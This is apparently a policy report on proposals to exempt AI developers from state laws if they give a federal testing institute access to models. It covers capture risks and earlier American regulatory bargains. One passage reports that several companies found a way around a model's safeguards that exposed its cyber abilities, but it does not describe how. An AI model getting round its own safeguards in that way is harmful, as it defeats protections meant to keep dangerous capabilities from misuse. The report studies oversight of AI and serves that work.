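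The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or require clearance before release. It offers no relief from state law. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that a separate draft bill dealt with preemption.

Christopher Koopman, who leads the think tank Abundance Institute, objected that the program was only partly voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA decides on the label using a classified benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory. His comment appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis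 by his lobbying firm, BGR.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with companies on August 4 but planned to share the details only with participants. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

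*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the August meeting. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Google as a participant. But attending a meeting does not commit a company to handing over a model, and no company publicly described a final agreement afterward. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August "we want access to all the models" but did not say which companies were taking part.

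The clearest public examples of early access came before the framework was ready. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

Relief from state law also could not give the program access to open models. The White House told developers that it would leave these models out, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), so a company could not submit one under this framework even if it wanted to.

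### The action against Fable 5

The government can also put pressure on developers, and it did so twice in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. The controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

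According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), saying the technique it had reviewed had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

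On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce lifted the controls the following week, after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. Officials therefore obtained a promise of cooperation on future models without offering any relief from state law.

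OpenAI faced milder pressure. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI called its decision to comply voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", in a blog post quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the limits after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

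OpenAI probably could have refused without breaking any law, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. "Voluntary" is therefore a matter of degree. In August 2024 a developer could turn down an agreement at little apparent risk, but by late June 2026 no company could easily estimate the risk of refusing a request.

This pressure can give developers a reason to cooperate, just as relief can. Suppose refusing access created a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost a developer $100 million, and cooperating removed that chance. Cooperating would then be worth an extra $10 million to the developer, more than the $6 million in relief in the earlier examples. These numbers are also invented.

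The Fable case suggests that cooperation may not remove the risk. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers for weeks before the launch, spending thousands of hours together trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. Anthropic still lost access to its market. Pressure of this kind could make developers less willing to share if they conclude that testing does not protect them, or that evaluators' findings could trigger export controls.

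The government's legal power is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel to apply export controls to a model or to access to one over the internet. Commerce had issued three advisory opinions treating remote use of cloud software as outside those controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If courts rule against Commerce, officials will have less leverage, and relief from state law could become a more useful incentive.

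Without offering relief, the federal government would still have other leverage, including government contracts, research funding and classified work, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. That leverage has legal limits. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models, but in August a federal court ordered the designation removed, according to CNN's Hadas Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

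### Access for private assessors

In autumn 2026, two developers let outside assessors examine them in ways that no state law then in force required. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

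OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

More companies have promised audits. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor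 model safety’*).

These arrangements are good evidence that some developers will give outsiders substantial access without relief from state law, but weaker evidence that they will do the same for the government. A company can choose its private assessors and negotiate what they see, and it may worry less that a nonprofit's findings will lead to an export ban. Private assessors also generally lack the classified knowledge that CAISI can draw on.

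State law may have encouraged the companies to give outside assessors access to their models. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors starting in 2028, and several companies had to explain why their models had hacked other organizations. A developer in that position might invite assessors early to prepare for the audit requirement or to prevent a stricter one. If so, preempting state law could reduce voluntary access.

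### Why present access may not be enough

Supporters of the exchange can accept this record and still doubt that participation will last. Developers signed when tests were small and officials' demands were modest. If the government begins to use the full 30 days for every major model, C will rise. The willing developer in the first table had V of 12 and C of 8. If C rose to 14, that developer would leave a program that offered no relief, but it would stay if R were 6, because V + R would be 18, which is more than C. Relief that ended when a company left could therefore make companies more likely to stay, which is a better argument for the exchange than the claim that nobody would join without relief.

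Some important companies may also remain outside voluntary testing. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that officials were pressing Meta in June to submit its models, and that the company hoped to sign an agreement "soon". CAISI's 2024 and 2026 announcements cover five developers, but not Meta or Amazon. Relief might persuade companies of that size to take part, since they face the heaviest state duties.

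Relief would do less for a start-up that trained a frontier model. State frontier laws require much less of developers with under $500 million in revenue, so its R would be small. Its C could be large relative to its budget, because it may have no security team or staff in Washington. Federal money for secure testing facilities, or federal staff to guide small companies through the process, would probably help it more than relief would.

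The access that developers already give may also be shallow. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on what happened to models, partly because nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI lacked the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. CAISI had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year in August, according to Gold.

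If the government lacks the capacity to test more models, relief would not fix that. An institute that can thoroughly examine only one model a month gains little when a second company offers full access. Relief could help if developers are refusing access that CAISI has the staff to use, but only if they had to grant that access to qualify.

### Evidence that would settle the question

For each major release since August 2024, four facts would reveal much of what is missing:

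- whether CAISI received the model, and how many days before release;
- whether it received a version without safeguards, and what else it could inspect;
- which of its requests the developer refused, and why;
- which tests CAISI skipped because it lacked staff or computing power.

If developers refused requests because of cost, and could show that state compliance used the same staff, the case for relief would be much stronger. If they granted nearly all the access CAISI could use, relief would add little. Developers' spending on state compliance and on federal testing would give rough values for R and C.

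New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, which will help show whether state duties discourage developers from voluntary testing. If they do, developers should give CAISI less access in the months afterward than in the months before. The comparison will be imperfect because federal pressure and the models will also change over that period, but if a developer withdrew and blamed the new law, that would be strong evidence for the exchange.

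The public has little of this information and may soon get less. The White House has kept its framework private, and in June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) referred to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Congress could require CAISI and the developers to provide the figures, in confidence if necessary, before it votes on any relief.

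## How the exchange would affect the testing institute's independence

CAISI's findings currently have no direct legal effect on the developers it tests. If testing earned relief from state law, CAISI's decisions to sign, renew or end an agreement could determine which companies had to obey that law. Those decisions could be worth a lot of money, so companies and politicians would have stronger reasons to try to influence them.

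### Three routes to capture

A public body is captured when it serves the companies it deals with instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly get the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Capture can happen without bribery. For example, an official might soften a report because she believes that a good relationship with the company matters more than one finding.

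One way companies could capture CAISI is through its dependence on them for access to models. CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and it has few other ways to learn what the model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that competition leads companies to keep much of their knowledge about frontier AI secret. If CAISI embarrasses a developer, it may not get to test the company's next model.

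CAISI could also come to depend on companies for staff or money. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, and some proposals would have developers pay for part of CAISI's work.

A company that cannot persuade the testers can also ask the commerce secretary or the White House to pressure them. Officials there may want a company they favor to keep its relief from state AI laws.

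### How immunity would change the pressure

Immunity from damages suits would put much more pressure on CAISI than relief from paperwork, because developers would have more to lose from a bad finding. To use invented figures, suppose a bad finding would cost a developer $10 million in delays and lost sales. The developer could reasonably spend up to that much on lawyers, lobbyists and technical experts to prevent it. If the finding also ended relief that saved the company $6 million a year in state compliance costs, the first-year stake would rise to $16 million. If it instead ended a shield against lawsuits with an expected cost of $200 million, the stake would be $210 million.

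CAISI's refusal to test a company would also matter more. Today the company loses some expert advice. Under the exchange, it would have to follow state rules that its competitors were exempt from, and it could complain to Congress that a small federal office was favoring some companies over others.

But immunity would also give CAISI something to withdraw, which is the best argument that the exchange would make it more independent. At present, developers have most of the leverage because they can end their agreements and stop providing their models. If leaving meant losing immunity, CAISI could insist on seeing a model earlier or on testing a version without safeguards. Its staff might also write franker reports if they worried less about losing access.

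The threat of withdrawing relief has limits. A company that has lost its relief has less reason to keep sharing models, so CAISI might lose access to the models of the developer that worried it most. Officials might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for a minor breach, and developers would know this. CAISI's leverage would also depend on how demanding the state laws were.

### What a developer must do to keep its relief

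The balance between pressure and leverage depends on the condition that Congress attaches to relief.

| Relief depends on | What a developer would want from CAISI | What CAISI could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an agreement | Easy terms | Little after the signature |
| Cooperating fully | Fewer requests and a generous definition of "fully" | Early access, versions without safeguards and answers to questions |
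| Fixing what CAISI finds | A milder finding or acceptance of a partial fix | Changes to the model or its safeguards |

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom proposed relief for developers that sign an agreement, and its March offer to the White House set no stricter condition. Because relief would not depend on test results, a bad finding would hurt a developer no more than it does now. Companies would have little new reason to dispute findings, but they would press hard for undemanding agreements, and CAISI would have almost no leverage after signing one.

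If relief depended on full cooperation, a developer that opened everything to the testers would keep its protection even if they found something alarming. CAISI could then use relief to get access without attaching legal consequences to its findings. The weakness is that a company could cooperate fully, learn that its model gave serious help to someone making a pathogen, and release the model anyway while remaining exempt from state law.

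Making relief depend on repairs would solve that problem but put the most pressure on the testers. Suppose the developer of the pathogen model added a filter and said the danger was gone. CAISI's staff would have to decide whether the filter was good enough, knowing that the company could lose its immunity if they rejected it. This condition would do the most for safety, but CAISI would therefore need more independence to apply it than to apply any other.

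The institute's independence also depends on who can revoke relief. CAISI's technical staff would know the evidence best, but they would lose access to a company's models if they ended its agreement. The commerce secretary would be less affected by that loss, but also has a duty to promote business. Giving the decision to CAISI's director might make little difference, since the secretary would appoint the director under the draft Great American AI Act, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A court would be better protected from pressure by companies and politicians, but it would be slower and would need clear standards and a record of what the testers found.

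Whether relief continues or expires by default also matters. Suppose relief had to be reviewed every year, and CAISI had enough staff to review only eight of ten developers. If relief continued until someone revoked it, the other two would keep their protection without a review. If it expired unless CAISI renewed it, those two would lose protection through no fault of their own, and they would have good reason to press for a quick approval.

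### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI is very small for a body that might make these decisions. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years ending on September 30, brought that year's total to about $15 million.

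The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while CAISI had about 30 in August. Transformer estimated the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) estimated it at about eight times. The estimates are consistent if the higher one excludes the loan.

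Transformer also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That may reflect CAISI's limited resources, or the companies may not have published what CAISI told them.

IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its AI readiness work under the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. None of these figures was meant to cover the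 cost of deciding which companies deserve an exemption from state law, hearing their appeals and defending the decisions in court.

IFP estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal civil service limit to compete with industry.

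Some of CAISI's best-known recruits have come from the companies it tests. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps an evaluator know where to look and what to ask for. But the exchange would make staff ties to developers a greater risk, because an employee who hoped to work for a developer later might have a say in whether that developer kept its immunity.

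### Who would pay the fees

The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI collect fees from large developers and auditors, and there is a good case for them. Developers create the need for testing and can afford it, and fees could grow with the number of models. CAISI would also depend less on annual funding from Congress, which has given it far less than its work requires.

CAISI could become financially dependent on the developers it tests. Suppose it received $20 million from Congress and $6 million from each of five developers in a voluntary program. Removing one developer would cost it 12% of its budget, enough to pay about 17 people, so CAISI would have a financial reason to overlook a breach. Bank regulators funded by fees from the banks they supervise have the same conflict of interest.

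If every large developer had to pay whether or not it took part in testing, CAISI would lose no money by removing one from testing. The draft is closer to this arrangement, since its summary describes fees on large developers generally and does not tie them to testing agreements. Fees would be much riskier if Congress added them to OpenAI's original offer, which let a company stop participating at any time.

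An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence on how much it matters who pays the tester. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors who checked factories for pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The results support preventing a tested company from choosing or paying the person who writes the report. They do not show that fees alone would corrupt a government institute, because the experiment changed several things at once and involved private auditors.

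A voluntary program must attract companies, even though CAISI does not compete for clients the way Bullock expects Illinois's AI auditors to. If CAISI's leaders measured success by the number of participants, they would have a reason, even without fees, to keep the tests easy.

IFP also supports creating a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and partnerships at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Donations would be less direct than a fee, but a developer seeking immunity could still donate to the institute deciding whether it gets immunity.

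If relief from state law depended on CAISI's judgment, the institute would need both adequate funding and independence. More money would not protect it from superiors who could suppress its findings. An independent institute with only 30 employees would have to accept many of the developers' claims without checking them.

### CAISI under political direction

CAISI's leaders have changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

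The public could also no longer see much of CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's order on early access to models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter posted by his office, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow publication where possible. He argued that CAISI's reports helped other researchers and had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models.

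The White House has since gained more control over CAISI. Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it in the spring, and by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

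A White House official defended the move by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some people also thought it could bring CAISI more prominence and money. This hope is reasonable, since CAISI seems to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5, even though it had apparently tested the model days earlier. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry.

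The evidence that CAISI is under political control is much stronger than the evidence that developers have captured it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that CAISI has kept testing models despite early expectations that it would turn from safety to accelerating AI. No public evidence shows that it softened a finding for a company. Several of the administration's decisions have hurt Anthropic, one of CAISI's longest-standing partners.

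The exchange would make this political control more valuable. Suppose two developers had equally weak safeguards, but one was on good terms with the White House and the other had criticized the president. Officials could renew the first company's relief from state law and revoke the second's, which could make companies afraid to speak out. Some members of Congress already worry about this kind of informal pressure. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the Obernolte–Trahan draft called for a study of how federal agencies press AI companies over the content of their systems.

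Outsiders would struggle to detect favoritism while the evaluations stayed private. In November the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Putting CAISI into statute would make it harder to abolish, and Transformer argued that this would help insulate it from politics. But a statute that let the commerce secretary choose the director would not by itself prevent another removal like Burns's. Some legislators have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. CAISI would also judge American companies while defending them against foreign regulation.

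### Without state enforcement as a second check

A bad decision at CAISI doesn't currently change a developer's duties under state law, but under the exchange it could keep a dangerous developer exempt from them.

Suppose CAISI fails to deal with a serious problem 30% of the time and state enforcement fails 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4). If political pressure then doubles CAISI's failure rate to 60%, both fail in 24% of cases. Without state law, the share of serious problems that get through would rise from 30% to 60%. The same loss of independence at CAISI therefore lets through 12 more problems in every hundred with state law in place, and 30 more without it.

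These rates are invented, and real failures would not be fully independent, since a company that hid something from CAISI might hide it from California too. Developers can also influence state governments, as the loss of New York's audit requirement suggests. But to avoid scrutiny everywhere, a company would have to win over several legislatures and attorneys general as well as the federal government. Under the exchange, it might need to persuade only one federal office, or the officials who oversee it.

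## How earlier American bargains of this kind worked

OpenAI presented its March 2025 offer as part of a "tradition" of trading access for relief but named no earlier case. Four American programs are similar enough to test the claim. Congress created two, a bank regulator shaped the third through its rules, and an industry association ran the fourth.

| Program | What companies gave | What they got | State law displaced? |
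|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Design and safety data, plus liability insurance | Limits on damages after a terrorist attack | Partly, in lawsuits only |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Technical data about cyberattacks | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing itself | Only laws that restrict the sharing |
| National bank charters under the 2004 rules | Submission to federal supervision | Freedom from many state lending laws | Yes, broadly |
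| Responsible Care (1988) | A promise to follow the industry's safety codes | A better reputation, and perhaps less new regulation | No |

### Liability limits for anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that sold airport scanners or guarded stadiums had reason to fear that one failure could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act, which lets a company voluntarily ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review its product and limit its liability.

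The first level of protection is designation. The statute, *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (U.S. Code, 2023), lists seven criteria for DHS to weigh. They include whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection.

A designated seller must carry liability insurance in an amount DHS certifies, and its total liability for an attack cannot exceed that amount. Suppose DHS required a scanner company to carry $50 million in insurance, and a bomb its scanner missed caused $400 million in losses. The victims together could recover at most $50 million from the company. They could not get punitive damages, and the court would subtract from their recovery whatever they had received from other sources, such as their own insurance.

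Certification, the second level, requires a closer review. The seller supplies safety and hazard analyses, and DHS decides whether the product will perform as intended, meet its specifications and be safe to use. DHS told one group of airport security vendors that they would have to demonstrate this through operational deployment. A certified seller can use the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build what the government ordered. Courts must presume that the defense applies unless the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving DHS information.

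The protection also covers customers. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) explains that people harmed in an attack can sue only the seller of the scanner, not the airport that used it. Designation lasts five to eight years, after which the seller has to renew it.

Companies were slow to apply at first. DHS approved three technologies in 2004, 46 in 2005, 84 in 2006 and only 29 in the first eight months of 2007, according to Nextgov's *Safety Act awards continue, although slower* (2007). The reviews were fairly cheap for the government. A White House assessment put the average cost of processing an application at $29,493 in 2007, down from $49,057 a year earlier. Ramish and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that thousands of products and services had received one of the two awards, but gave no exact count. The list now includes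 airports, stadiums and a growing number of cybersecurity products.

Courts have barely tested the SAFETY Act. The best-known case followed the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, in which a gunman fired into a concert crowd from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts. In 2018 MGM sued victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing because the concert's security contractor had certification under the act. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* quoted the lawyer Brian Finch, who called the suit the act's first test and thought MGM was interpreting the law too broadly. The law applies only if the homeland security secretary determines that an event was an act of terrorism, and the secretary had not done so for the shooting. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided whether the act protected it.

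The SAFETY Act displaces state law only in part. Victims have to sue in federal court, which still applies the law of the state where the attack happened to decide who is at fault, unless that law conflicts with federal law. The act does not excuse sellers from state safety regulations. If a state required scanner companies to report malfunctions, a certified company would still have to report them.

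The number of awards is good evidence that companies value liability limits, but much weaker evidence that the limits made anyone safer, because some of these products would have reached the market anyway and few have faced a real attack.

### Protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer to OpenAI's description, because companies give the government information and get legal protection. They can share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address of a server that criminals are using or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the file.

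*Protection from liability* (U.S. Code, 2024) bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving this information, or for monitoring computer systems to find it, if the company follows the act. Another section of the U.S. Code protects trade secrets, keeps the shared data out of public records and lets competitors exchange it without violating antitrust law. Regulators generally may not use the data to take action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when developing cybersecurity rules.

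The protection covers little beyond the sharing itself. Suppose criminals break into a bank, and the bank sends DHS the address of the server they used. A customer cannot sue the bank for sending the address, but can still sue if the bank's weak security exposed the customer's savings records. The state can also still penalize the bank for failing to notify its customers on time.

The preemption clause is equally narrow. Under *Construction and preemption* (U.S. Code), the act overrides a state law only if it "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the act authorizes. A state could not ban companies from sending threat data to DHS, but it could still require them to secure their systems.

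Under the same section, the act gives agencies no authority to make a contract depend on whether a company shares indicators, or to withhold their own indicators from companies that share none. OpenAI's offer, by contrast, would have used an easier route to government contracts to attract participants.

Official reviews of the act are mostly favorable. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, concluded that the act had helped companies and agencies share threat data. Before 2015, companies had no readily available way to share such data. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved further in 2023 and 2024, and that agencies knew of no harm to privacy.

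Participation in the main automated system looks much worse. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) counted 252 non-federal participants in 2020 and only 87 in 2024. The volume of data depended heavily on a few participants. Volume fell from about 12 million indicators in 2020 to about 800,000 in 2022, after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million stopped participating. It recovered to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because of one private company, which supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants.

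These figures cover only one system, and companies also share information about threats by email, in meetings and through other programs. But the figures give reason to doubt that legal relief keeps companies in a voluntary program. The legal protection was the same in 2024 as in 2020, yet nearly two-thirds of the outside participants had left. DHS OIG blamed inadequate outreach by the agency that runs the system. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), had found limited progress in improving the quality of the data, which also affects whether joining is worth a company's time.

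The protection also did not remove companies' legal worries. Justice Department officials told the inspectors general that some companies still feared sharing could raise antitrust problems, even though the act specifically addresses antitrust. Others thought cooperating with law enforcement could bring trouble from regulators. A statutory promise of protection might not fully reassure AI developers either.

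The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. President Trump signed one extension on February 3, 2026, which applied retroactively and ran until September 30, 2026, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another protects companies until December 11, 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the act through 2035. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a standoff of more than a year over renewal.

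The industries' campaign is evidence that they value even this narrow protection. Because the relief is temporary, a company that shares data during a lapse cannot be sure that Congress will extend protection retroactively, although the act still protects information shared before it expired.

### National bank charters and state lending laws

National banks got the relief most similar to what OpenAI requested. Since the 1860s, American banks have been able to choose between a state and a federal charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises banks with a federal charter. Its examiners can inspect a bank's records, order it to change its practices and penalize it if it refuses.

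In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending, and other states followed. These laws typically restricted large fees and early repayment penalties on expensive mortgages, or stopped lenders from repeatedly refinancing a loan to collect new fees. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) adopted rules exempting national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending. Those banks instead had to follow a much shorter federal rule, which banned unfair or deceptive practices and loans based mainly on the value of the borrower's home rather than the borrower's ability to repay.

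The OCC had a serious argument, because a bank that lent in every state faced different definitions of a predatory loan, and a badly drafted law could cut off credit to honest borrowers. Georgia's 2002 law exposed investors who bought mortgages to so much liability that a major credit rating agency refused to rate securities containing many of them, and lenders began to leave the state. But Georgia's legislature amended the law within months, before the OCC acted, so the episode also supports the claim that states can correct their mistakes.

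In *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White compared mortgages made before and after the 2004 rules. Within states that had strong lending laws, they compared national banks, which no longer had to follow those laws, with lenders that still did. They also looked at states without strong laws, where preemption should have changed little.

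In a 2010 version of the study, the default risk on fixed-rate refinance mortgages in states with strong laws rose after preemption by about 40% for the exempted national banks and about 20% for independent lenders that still had to follow state law. The 20% rise is roughly what would have happened to the national banks anyway as the housing market worsened, so the researchers took the difference as evidence that preemption increased the risk.

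This is good evidence, but not proof. Nobody assigned banks to charters at random, and national banks may have changed their business in 2004 for other reasons. The effect varied by mortgage type. Preemption also cannot explain the whole foreclosure crisis, because independent mortgage companies, which the OCC's rules did not protect, made a large share of the riskiest loans.

A later study, Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), used a different method and also found large effects. It compared counties where national banks had a large market share with counties where they had a small one, and found that preemption increased lending where national banks were strong. It estimated that a 10% increase in lending raised house price growth by 3.3%, and that prices and employment later fell sharply. Borrowers benefited from easier credit for a few years, so the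 policy looked better at the time than it did afterward.

The OCC had a financial reason to please banks, because it gets almost all its money from fees on the banks it supervises, and a bank that switches to a state charter stops paying them. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved from state to national charters in 2004. Preemption may not have been the reason, since JPMorgan was merging with Bank One, which already had national charters.

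The clearest example of this danger is the Office of Thrift Supervision, another federal regulator, which oversaw savings banks and also claimed broad preemption of state law. Its largest client, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. A 2011 report by a Senate investigations subcommittee found that examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the agency mostly relied on the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

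Federal supervisors are sometimes stricter than state ones, however. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) examined state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners downgraded the banks about twice as often. They came from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, not the OCC, so the study does not justify the 2004 rules. But it weakens the assumption that moving oversight from states to Washington necessarily makes it more lenient.

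Congress narrowed preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A state consumer finance law is now generally preempted only if it discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The OCC must make preemption decisions case by case and support them with substantial evidence. Banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption from state law, and state attorneys general gained the power to enforce some federal consumer rules against national banks. Congress also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and created a consumer regulator, and states may set stricter rules than that regulator does.

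Dodd-Frank left banks able to choose their charter and the OCC dependent on fees. Fourteen years after it passed, banks and states were still in court over what its new test meant. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), which concerned a New York law on interest for mortgage borrowers, the Supreme Court told lower courts to examine how much a state law actually interferes with a bank's powers.

### The chemical industry's voluntary program

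In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a program that its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning, and reported their own progress to the association. The program did not exempt them from state or federal law, but they could hope to regain public trust and avoid stricter rules.

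Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic emissions each year. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

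Companies in the program polluted more than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly. The researchers thought that, without penalties, a company could benefit from the program's reputation while doing little to earn it. Emissions were falling across the industry, so the results do not mean that members' pollution rose. Companies with the worst records may also have had the hardest plants to clean up.

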